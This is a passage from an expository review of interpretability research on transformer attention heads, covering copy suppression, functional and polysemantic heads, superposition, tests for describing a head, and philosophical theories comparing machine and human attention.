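Arnold and Gröbner measured each head's part in this by computing what they call its "logit vote". They took the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at a hidden patch, calculated its dot product with the output vectors for black tokens, and subtracted its dot product with those for white tokens. If a head adds (0.4, −0.2), and the output vectors are (1, 0) for black and (0, 1) for white, its vote is 0.4 − (−0.2), or 0.6 in favour of black. This works because the heads' contributions add up in the residual stream, although the final normalisation rescales the total.

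The running total stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and moved clearly towards the triangle only in the last layer. Many heads in the later layers had large votes in opposite directions. L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0) favoured the dart, but the heads that favoured the triangle had a larger combined effect. Describing BEiT's attention as completing convex shapes would therefore fit the outcome but would be wrong about L9H6.

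The vote measures a head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. L0H9, a head in the first layer, had a small vote that consistently favoured the triangle. When Arnold and Gröbner multiplied its output by 0.3, BEiT's predictions shifted from the triangle to the dart. The vote was too small to explain this shift, so most of the effect probably passes through later layers.

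The intervention shows that L0H9 affects the completion, but not that the head represents a preference for convex shapes. The hidden notch is roughly a triangle with two sides against the black dart and one against the white background, so most of its border is black. A model that simply extended the colour around most of the gap would therefore also tend to choose black, and scaling down a head that does this would favour the dart too. Testing shapes for which convexity and the surrounding colour favour different answers would separate the two explanations. Votes also don't show where a head's attention weight goes, so they can't establish whether L0H9 groups patches, selects one or averages over all of them. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they studied one model and only artificial shapes.

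### Functional heads in vision-language models

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that specialise in particular parts of answering questions about images. They used GPT-4.1 to divide 1,409 questions into 5,744 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions, and human annotators checked the results. Three functions concern vision: recognising basic features such as colour, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five include arithmetic and inference.

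The team trained a probe for each combination of head and function. Each probe is a simple classifier that takes the head's output while the model answers a question and predicts whether the question belongs to that function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7 per cent of heads had a probe accuracy above 0.9 for any of the functions. Heads linked to inference were more common in later layers, while those linked to arithmetic were spread throughout the model.

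A successful probe shows that a head's output contains information about the type of question, but not that the head performs the function. Arithmetic questions tend to have numbers as answers, for instance, so a head that merely responds to digits could score well. The probes also received the average output of all the heads in the same layer, so a high score may partly reflect the other heads.

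For this reason, the team's interventions are more informative. They took the 10 per cent of heads with the best probes for each function and reduced the heads' outputs almost to zero, then did the same with equally many random heads. These are the accuracies for recognising objects and scenes, where an answer counts as correct if its wording or meaning is close enough to a reference:

| Model | Random heads masked | Functional heads masked |
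| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.75% | 76.61% |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.25% | 65.97% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 67.64% | 63.48% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 38.65% | 21.24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.06% | 16.67% |

Masking the functional heads did more damage in all five models, but the difference ranged from 4 to 69 percentage points. In the Qwen model, accuracy fell from 89.76 per cent to zero on arithmetic and from 90.13 to 1.27 per cent on inference. Drops this large might mean the model could no longer answer any kind of question, in which case the heads would be important but not specialised.

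Jiang and colleagues therefore also masked the heads for one function and tested another, for example masking the heads for recalling language knowledge and testing visual knowledge. This did less damage than masking the tested function's own heads, which is better evidence of specialisation than the comparison with random heads. But functions such as "inference" are much broader than anything a single head computes. Two heads could both be necessary for recognising objects, one averaging an object's patches and the other passing the result to the position where the model answers, and masking them would not reveal the difference.

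## Checking a description against a head's whole behaviour

Most of the descriptions so far come from prompts that researchers wrote to bring out one behaviour, such as sentences about John and Mary or short lists of fruit. These prompts make experiments easy to control, but a head may behave differently on other kinds of text. A few research groups have tried to describe what heads do on ordinary text and to measure how much of a head's effect the description covers.

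### Copy suppression

Early studies of GPT-2 small found a few heads that make the correct answer less likely. In the John and Mary sentences, they lower the probability of "Mary", while the name mover heads raise it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained what one of these heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), does across ordinary text.

Given "All's fair in love and", GPT-2's earlier layers raise the logit of "love" because that word has already appeared. The query of head L10H7 contains this prediction and matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head gives that token much of its attention. The head's OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love", leaving more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

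L10H7 attends to "love" and subtracts its content, whereas a copying head adds it. The two heads look much alike on an attention map because both put their weight on the same token. Only the first half of the retrieval description, in which a cue leads to a matching item, fits L10H7 well.

McDougall and colleagues first checked the mechanism in the head's matrices for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In 84.7 per cent of cases, if the head attends only to one token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". If the query contains only the prediction of one token, the key for that same token gets the highest score in 95.7 per cent of cases.

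To find out how much of the head's behaviour this description covers, the team removed everything else the head does. They kept the contributions to the head's output from the 5 per cent of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages. They then reduced each remaining contribution to the part that lowers the contributing token's own logit.

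They compared the model's predictions with and without this reduction using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The share of the head's effect that the description explains is

1 − D_reduced/D_average

where D_reduced is the divergence caused by reducing the head as described, and D_average is the divergence caused by replacing the head's whole contribution with its average. If these were 0.0023 and 0.0100, the share would be 77 per cent. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, the result was 76.9 per cent.

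| What remains of L10H7 | Share of its effect preserved |
| --- | --- |
| Only contributions from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Only the part of each contribution that suppresses its own token | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Original outputs, with attention recalculated from the predictions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments for each token | 61% |

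The first row supports the selection description, because the head keeps nearly all of its effect when 95 per cent of the tokens contribute only an average. The last two rows show where the account is weakest. The main test kept the attention weights the model had computed, so it didn't test whether the prediction determines how large those weights are. When the team recalculated the weights using only the part of the query that represents each token's prediction, most of the effect disappeared. Some of it returned when they let a prediction of "prison" also match "prisons" and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It is therefore clearer what L10H7 writes than what determines how strongly it responds in a given sentence.

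The share of the head's effect that the description explains also depends on the measure. Using the change in loss instead of KL divergence, the share was 82 per cent when gains and losses on different tokens could cancel out, but only 45 per cent when they couldn't. L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them, so much of its effect can cancel out. KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If an ablation halves the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.0005 and leaves the other proportions unchanged, the loss rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002.

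The figure of 76.9 per cent should also be judged against a baseline above zero, because the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in GPT-2's last three layers. None of them scored as high as L10H7, but a score of 50 per cent would be weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression.

Copy suppression helps explain why ablating a name mover head does less damage than expected. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses that prediction less, which partly compensates for the ablation. In the John and Mary sentences, L10H7 and a similar head account for 39 per cent of the compensation.

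### Replacing attention patterns with programs

McDougall and colleagues needed a whole paper to describe one head. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated part of the work by having a language model write a short Python program for each head. The program takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights.

Hayes and colleagues first recorded each head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each head, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 examples of the largest weights and asked for a program that would reproduce the pattern on new sentences. Claude revised the program once after seeing its best and worst results. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, for about $150. They then searched this library for the program that best fitted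 each head.

They scored each program by its overlap with the real weights. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and Â_ij is the program's prediction, the overlap is

Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The smaller numbers in each pair add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The program has misplaced 0.2 of the weight. In general, if it misplaces an average share t of the weight, the overlap is (1 − t)/(1 + t), so an overlap of 0.69 means that about 18 per cent is misplaced.

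| Model | Mean overlap of the best program (main text) | The same, from the paper's appendix | Mean overlap of the program written for that head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 79% | Not given | Not given |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the first two models, with no explanation. BERT's heads were much harder to fit. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the overlap rises with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles, but three models from different families are too few to establish this.

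The program that best fit a head was nearly always written for a different head. A head's own program was the best fit in only 4.2 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 0.1 per cent in TinyLlama. The result therefore looks more like a catalogue of common patterns, in which researchers can look up the nearest match, than 1,664 separate explanations. Such a catalogue is still useful, but a program can match a head well without capturing what is particular to that head.

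Many of the best-fitting programs just attend to the first token, which usually acts as a sink. A program can easily achieve high overlap with a head that mostly attends to the first token, yet miss the behaviour that matters. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token at 95 per cent of positions and on a relevant word at the rest. A program that always chooses the first token has an overlap of 0.95/1.05, or 0.90, but misses every position where the head moves information. The paper's baselines use random tokens, a random column or equal weights, so they don't show how well always attending to the first token would do.

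A better test is to put the programs into the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' output, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. An increase of that size lowers the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 14 per cent.

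They compared this with giving each head a program from a different category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent after they replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads. That was worse than deleting the heads, probably because the wrong programs moved weight from sinks to irrelevant words. The comparison shows that a very wrong pattern does harm, but it doesn't show that the chosen program is accurate.

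Deletion is the more demanding control. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, which suggests that the model hardly needed the heads the programs fitted best on these stories.

The same problem affects the results on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy hardly fell when programs replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture those heads' roles almost completely. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Over most of that range, scores on these benchmarks can't show whether a program describes a head correctly, because removing the head gives a similar score.

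Even a program that reproduced a head's attention weights exactly would describe only where the head attends, because the model's own OV circuit still determines what the head writes. Such a program for L10H7 would not show whether the head copies "love" or suppresses it.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The simple vocabulary of TinyStories may also leave some of a head's functions unused. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presented a tool from Anthropic for examining heads over a broad sample of text. The tool displays passages on which a head is most active, and can break an attention score into products of features. The team used it on four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

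The simplest case was a variant of the induction head that matches sounds instead of words. In one poem, a line ends with "dream" and a later one with "gleam". At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The attention score comes mainly from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and words across languages. The usual test for induction heads checks for exact repetition, so it would miss much of what these heads do.

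An early-layer head had previously appeared in research on how Haiku keeps track of the length of a line. On a broad range of text, Luger and colleagues found that it does three unrelated things:

- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps to measure the line.
- In a year such as 1776, which Haiku reads as "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

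These might have been three examples of one rule, such as attending to the start of the current unit. To check, the team looked for the directions in which the head's queries, keys and outputs vary most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. This supports treating the behaviours as distinct, although the directions with a lot of variation needn't be the ones that determine attention. The team also tried different years in the same sentence and found something the earlier examples had not shown, which is that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, though Haiku splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

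A broader look at another head led to a more general description rather than a longer list of behaviours. Previous work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained such a question. In dialogue and in tasks such as sentiment classification, it also matched a key feature for relevant content with a query feature for being about to produce that content, then copied the content. Luger and colleagues now think the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which item is about to come up.

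However, the features differ from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. The head's key matrix maps different "relevant content" features close together, even though they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and this is the best evidence that the cases are instances of one function. The team remains unsure because it has no description precise enough to test on every passage. Almost anything a head copies could count as "relevant" after the fact, so the general description may be true only because it rules out too little.

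The last head attends to an item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities were all in one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head gave more weight from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other. Picking a city at random would give 20 per cent.

In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's matrices turn them into queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is close to zero. The foreign city gets the highest score because the head lowers the scores of the others. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

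On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. One passage about a trip to Zambia mentioned Ivory Coast, and from "Ivory" the head gave 0.87 of its weight to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the team changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries in its place, the median weight was 0.27.

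This fits the idea that a matching country suppresses attention, but only loosely. In the test sentences, the country attends to a city that doesn't belong, whereas here the country itself doesn't belong. The median of 0.27 also suggests that something besides the mismatch made the weight from "Ivory" so large. The 98 per cent result is strong evidence for one mechanism in this head, but it doesn't measure how often that mechanism explains the head's behaviour. The tests also measure only where the weight goes, so they don't show what the head writes.

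### One head with several functions

Like the line-width head, other heads can have several functions. *Successor Heads (2023)* describes a head that can predict the next item in a sequence, such as "third" after "second", but also helps complete acronyms and copies earlier words. Researchers call such heads polysemantic.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) broke the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small into features and inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were clearly related in only 14 heads, so the team estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads have at least two functions.

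This estimate is rough because it depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as related, and because a single general function could produce features that look unrelated, as Haiku's answer-selection head shows. The team confirmed one case without using features. L10H2 copies digits from earlier in a text and helps to complete web addresses. On test sets for each behaviour, ablating L10H2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

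Ablation alone wouldn't have uncovered the two functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts them all at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible. The review also suggests that heads in larger models take on more functions, whereas Hayes and colleagues explain their better fits in larger models by suggesting that heads there take on fewer. Neither has measured functions per head across model sizes, and the better fits could also come from larger models having a larger share of heads that attend to the first token.

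A head can have several functions without making its output ambiguous. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to both years and surnames, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two. A head's output can have 64 or more dimensions, so the head can write information about years in one direction and surnames in another, and later layers can read each separately. Luger and colleagues have proposed but not yet run a test of this, which would split their line-width head into three heads that each perform one function and together reproduce the original output.

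Two heads can also share a label and behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that one of them, L5H1, mainly responds when at least two tokens repeat. They took text where "A B C" is followed later by "A B" and changed the second "A" to a random token. L5H1's average weight on "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still gave "C" a weight of 0.43. Calling both "induction heads" is correct but would mislead someone trying to predict which one responds to a single repeated token.

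### One function spread over several heads

A function may also be spread across several heads. For example, two heads might each add half of a useful vector, along with other components that cancel when the heads' outputs are summed. Neither head would make much sense on its own. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that jointly represent more features than there are neurons.

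In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported preliminary evidence in *Progress on Attention* that some functions are spread over several heads. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, made up of 100,000 features that each move one kind of information between tokens. A feature could use any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the team restricted every feature to one head's pattern, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In a separate experiment, a set of features trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two sets trained on one layer each, so some functions may extend over layers as well.

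The result shows that mixing patterns from several heads gives a simpler account of the layer, but not that the individual heads are unintelligible. Two induction heads with slightly different patterns, like those in GPT-2's layer 5, could also make a mixture work better, even though one can describe each separately.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with many small units that have attention weights like a head's but write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and only 64 are active at any token. The method recovered units for induction, copy suppression, succession and attention sinks. About a quarter of the units corresponded to more than one original head. One of these, which predicts "you" by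 induction, was split almost equally between two induction heads.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, studying the units gave a more detailed account of arithmetic than one would expect from studying whole heads. For "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers between 27 and 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond.

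The number of units depends partly on the method. Because each unit writes in one direction, a head that can copy any word has to be split into many units, such as one for "you" and another for surnames. Luger and colleagues argue that it may be better to treat such a head as having one function. Accuracy also dropped when He and colleagues made the query and key matrices smaller, so they had groups of units share the same matrices. The units' attention weights are therefore not fully independent. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) adds that methods of this kind don't directly test whether superposition exists.

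In 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a function that is hard to see in any single head but clear when several are examined together. The 2025 results are consistent with this because they are statistical and don't isolate such a case. Until someone isolates one, there is stronger evidence that heads share functions than that these functions are hard to see in any single head.

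Describing the head as a single unit thus works well for copy suppression in L10H7 but poorly for Haiku's line-width head, whose three behaviours each need their own description. Researchers can't tell in advance which kind of head they are studying. A narrow experiment may find a real function and miss the others, or find one example of something broader.

### Four tests for a description

These cases suggest four tests, each of which can expose errors that the others miss.

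The first check is to predict the attention pattern and then change the input. If a head supposedly attends to a word because the model is about to predict it, changing the prediction should move the attention weight, and changing unrelated words should not. It helps to test values across the description's whole range, because testing only a few years would not have revealed the limit at 1986.

The second test concerns what the head writes. One method, developed in *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), is to look for inputs that leave a head's output almost unchanged. Whatever these inputs have in common is what the output represents. The paper applies this to a small transformer trained to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The first layer stores the count at the token for that letter, and a head in the second layer moves it to the final colon. The attention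 map alone would suggest that this head copies the letter, because the colon attends only to that token. But the head's output stayed nearly the same when the letter changed and the count didn't.

Kissane and colleagues used altered prompts to correct a description of what heads write in the John and Mary task. Earlier researchers had concluded that GPT-2's induction heads pass on information about the position of the repeated name. Features in the heads' output suggested that this information is instead about whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text that shifted every position, but the same order around "and". This preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0 per cent. Outputs from prompts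 that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.

The third test uses a broad sample of ordinary text, including passages where the head is only weakly active. It checks whether the behaviour appears wherever the description predicts it, and whether the description covers the cases where the head is active. A common automated version gives a language model the description and asks it to predict a component's activity on new text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that a high score may reflect the model's own skill at spotting patterns. Low scores are also common. In an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

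The last test is substitution, in which the researcher replaces the head with something that does only what the description says and measures how closely the model's behaviour matches the original. A program like those of Hayes and colleagues can supply the attention weights, but the substitute must also compute the head's output. The researcher then needs to compare the result with what happens when the head is deleted and when it is replaced by the simplest available rule, such as always attending to the first token. If the model does equally well without the head, the researcher has to repeat the test on text where the head matters. If a substitute for one head fails, replacing a group of heads together may show whether the function is spread over them.

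McDougall and colleagues ran versions of all four tests on L10H7. The description did well on the head's output and on the substitution that kept the original attention weights. It did worst when it also had to account for those weights. Jermyn and colleagues consider accounting for attention weights the main remaining problem in understanding attention.

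## Attention as the act of an agent

People talked about attention long before researchers used the word for a weighted sum. At a party, someone can listen to one friend and ignore the other voices, usually because they want to follow what the friend is saying. When researchers write that a head "attends" to a token, the word suggests that the head does something similar. Whether it does depends partly on what attention is in people, which psychologists and philosophers disagree about.

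### Limited capacity and competition

One long-standing view is that agents need attention because their processing capacity is limited. Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 that people can process only a little of what reaches their senses, so attention filters out the rest. Anne Treisman suggested in 1964 that the filter weakens the rest instead of blocking it. In a 1999 experiment, people counted basketball passes in a video, and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) reviews this work and compares it with transformers. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) also describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

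The theory of biased competition describes how the brain might select what to attend to. Signals from different objects compete, and a person's current task gives some of them an advantage. Someone looking for a red mug is therefore more likely to notice red things. A loud noise or a sudden movement can also draw attention, even if the task gives it no advantage.

### Selecting what to act on

The psychologist Alan Allport pointed out in 1987 that people might need attention even if they had unlimited processing capacity. Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action* builds a philosophical theory on Allport's ideas.

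Suppose a person could kick either a football or a basketball with either leg. She has four possible kicks but can make only one at a time. Even if her brain could work out all four at once, she would do nothing until one ball guided one leg. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because she has to match one of many inputs with one of many responses. On his account, she attends to the football when she selects it to guide her kick, and her intention influences which ball she selects. The same applies to thinking. To recall the capital of Germany, she has to draw on what she knows about Germany and leave out what she knows about France.

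In Wu's view, selection alone isn't attention. A machine that sorts gumballs by size makes selections, and so does a single neuron that responds to one kind of stimulus, but neither acts on an intention. He also holds that attention belongs to the whole person. Parts of the brain can help cause it, but they don't attend. Wu argues that if a subsystem registered a glass's exact position but the person herself did not, her own perception would not be guiding her hand as she reached for the glass.

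In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu later relies on a weaker claim, that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. He points out that standard experiments assume this. In one, participants hear two streams of speech and repeat one aloud, and researchers treat the repeated stream as the one they attend to. Researchers also credit bees with attention because bees can respond selectively to one location, although they have no neocortex, the part of the brain that most attention research on primates examines.

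Even the weaker claim has critics. When people watch a rapid series of items, they often miss the second of two targets, an effect called the attentional blink. In one study, the effect disappeared when the second target was two groups of circles and people had to report which group had the larger average size. The philosopher Denis Buehler concludes that people can select something for a task without attending to it. Wu replies that the study rules out only focused attention, and that people could still have spread their attention over the whole group.

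Two other objections concern the full theory, on which attention is selection for action. *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* considers cases in which something captures a person's attention, as a sudden bang does. It argues that Wu must either deny that these are cases of attention or loosen the theory so much that it counts many inattentive episodes as attentive. Henry, in *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*, asks whether attending is itself an action. If it is, it seems to need an earlier act of attending, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to play no part in it. In *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu describes attention as a part of action, with no extra ingredient, which suggests a way to stop the regress. According to Wu, Allport himself doubts that all attention is selection for action.

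### Priorities, and whether attention is one thing

Sebastian Watzl's theory depends less on action. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, summarises it as the view that attention organises a person's stream of consciousness by priority, with some contents at the centre and others at the edge. Someone reading in a café might have the story at the centre and the music at the edge without preparing to do anything about either.

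Attention weights also rank tokens, but each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads produces its own ranking at every position. The model adds up the heads' outputs without merging their rankings into a single order of priorities.

Britt Anderson doubts that psychologists should use the concept of attention at all. In *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, Anderson (2021) recalls arguing ten years earlier that attention is not a "thing", and that treating it as one makes people think they have an explanation when they don't. For example, saying that someone missed the gorilla "because they weren't paying attention" may just repeat that they missed it. *No one knows what attention is* cites Anderson for this problem of circular explanations.

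A dispute about vision shows how this can happen in research. Sometimes people can't identify a briefly shown shape if a few dots around it stay on the screen after it disappears. One explanation was that attention reaches the shape's location too late and finds only a degraded trace. *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking* objects that this explanation specifies no mechanism for attention and uses the word as a vaguer name for what an earlier theory had explained by signals returning from later to earlier stages of processing.

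Anderson's objection applies to the claim that a head gave most of its weight to "peach" because it was paying attention to the fruit. That claim only describes the weight again. Sharma and colleagues gave a better explanation for their filter heads by moving the query to another list and swapping the keys, which showed what produced the weight. The objection doesn't affect the formula for a head, because anyone can calculate an attention weight.

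### What a single head has and lacks

A head can make the same token more or less influential depending on the context. Raising one token's score also lowers the weights of the others. In the first worked example of softmax, tokens A, B and C had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and A's weight was 0.665. If B's score rises to 3, A's weight falls to 0.259, although A's score hasn't changed.

Limited capacity is a weaker point of resemblance. A head computes scores for all the tokens it can attend to, and the feed-forward layers process every position regardless of its weight. Giving a token a low weight therefore doesn't reduce the model's computation, whereas Broadbent's filter reduces how much the brain has to process. A head's output does have limited capacity, at 64 numbers per position in the original transformer. On Wu's account, attention doesn't depend on limited capacity, so this comparison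 hardly matters.

Filter heads come closest to having a task, because the condition in their queries favors some tokens over others, much as a person's task favors some stimuli in biased competition. But the condition comes from the prompt and changes with it. Other heads have a more stable function, such as induction. Even so, training adjusts a head's matrices to reduce the whole model's loss, and the head has no separate goal at which it could register success or failure.

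A head also has no obvious counterpart to control over attention. People can notice that their mind has wandered and return to what they were doing. A head computes its weights once for each position, using matrices that stay fixed after training, and has no part that checks the result and changes it. In Henry's terms, this avoids the regress because no earlier selection is needed, but it makes the head's "attending" look more like a reflex than an action.

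The comparison with action also fails because a head has many inputs but no choice of responses to match with them, since its OV circuit fixes what it writes for each one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer about the banana's colour depended on which group of heads attended to "banana". The choice between "Yes" and "No" therefore involved several heads and the later layers that used their output. By Wu's standard, a head is more like the neuron than the person, because it selects and may help to cause attention in a larger system but doesn't itself attend.

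### How much do the differences matter?

Zhao and colleagues accept that people and transformers both process information selectively and in context, but they stress that transformers can process all their input in parallel, that their attention depends only on data and training, and that they have no beliefs, goals or intentions of the kind that direct human attention. Lindsay is more cautious and says only that the relationship between biological and artificial attention "is not always clear".

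The second difference needs some qualification because, although training fixes a head's matrices, the model computes new attention weights for every input, and that input can include an instruction. A request for the fruit in a list, for example, influences the weights as part of the input. Transformers have no separate pathway by which a goal could act on attention.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, put more weight on what the two have in common. They agree that the mechanisms are very different, but in both, the system selects some features to have more influence on later processing and therefore on behaviour, and they consider this the deeper principle. It is a reasonable basis for comparing whole systems, but it is very broad. A feed-forward layer would satisfy it by amplifying one feature and suppressing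 another. The principle also gives no reason to call an attention head an agent, because the behaviour belongs to the whole network.

### Training networks to predict their own attention

Farrell and colleagues used this principle to test attention schema theory, a theory about people. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it predict and control what it attends to. Because attention strongly affects behaviour, a similar model of other people's attention should help predict what they will do.

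The team had two hypotheses about artificial networks. A network that learns to predict its own attention might get better at judging the attention of other networks. Its own attention might also become more regular, and so easier for other networks to judge.

All the networks had a transformer block with six heads. Those with an attention schema also had a recurrent module that received the block's output. This module helped to predict the network's final attention scores and to produce a mask that set some of the original scores to zero. In training, classifying images correctly had a weight of 0.95 and predicting the final attention scores 0.05.

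Each network first learned to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The team saved the attention scores that this "sender" produced on 730 images and made a shuffled copy of each set. A "receiver", which had learned to classify different pictures, then had to distinguish the real scores from the shuffled ones. The team retrained only the receiver's final layers, using 1,314 labelled examples. These are the average accuracies over 27 measurements, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

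| Sender | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Both hypotheses have some support, but the second has much more. Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 6 for the receiver. The receiver's schema added 10 points when the sender also had one and less than 2 when it didn't.

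The large effect may come from the mask, though, rather than from self-prediction. For senders with a schema, the team saved the scores after the mask had set some to zero, while for the others it saved the ordinary scores. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to distinguish from a shuffled copy, even if the network hasn't learned to predict it. Testing a sender that has the mask but no training in self-prediction would separate the two explanations.

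A second experiment checked whether the schema helps simply by making a network more complex. The team retrained networks on a new pair of picture categories and found no significant difference between those with a schema and those without. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the test's statistical power was only 11 per cent by the team's estimate. The experiment also doesn't address the effect of the mask on the sender's scores.

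In the last experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing the other's current choice, and they shared the reward

0.5N/(1 + 1.7M)

where N is the number of newly coloured pixels and M is the number that both networks chose. Ten new pixels earn 5 points if there is no overlap, but only 1.85 if the networks overlap on one. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. The average overlap was 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively.

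In the mixed pairs, the network with a schema coloured few pixels and its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the schema made the first network easier to predict. But a partner that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even without predicting which ones it will colour, so the result doesn't clearly support this explanation.

These experiments test the effects of building self-modelling into a network and training it, but they don't test agency in an ordinary head, which has no module for predicting its own weights and receives no reward for doing so. The mask gives the network a limited way to revise its attention, but that ability belongs to the network as a whole and depends on parts that researchers added to a standard transformer.

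### The head and the whole model

A whole model can meet conditions for attending that its heads don't, just as a person can attend although a neuron can't. When a language model writes out a plan, the plan becomes part of its input and can affect its later queries. A model connected to other software can also run searches or edit files, so what it selects from a text can guide what it does next.

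Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss two accounts of agency in language models. For Patrick Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition, but designers set most of their goals, so the systems lack desires in a more human sense. Leonard Dung holds that agency comes in degrees along several dimensions. Language models pursue objectives to some extent, but they have little autonomy because they need someone to prompt them.

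Applying Wu's theory to a whole model would therefore be less far-fetched than applying it to a head. The example of bees suggests that an unfamiliar mechanism is no obstacle. It is harder to tell whether the model is a subject with intentions of its own, and we can't determine that from its attention weights.

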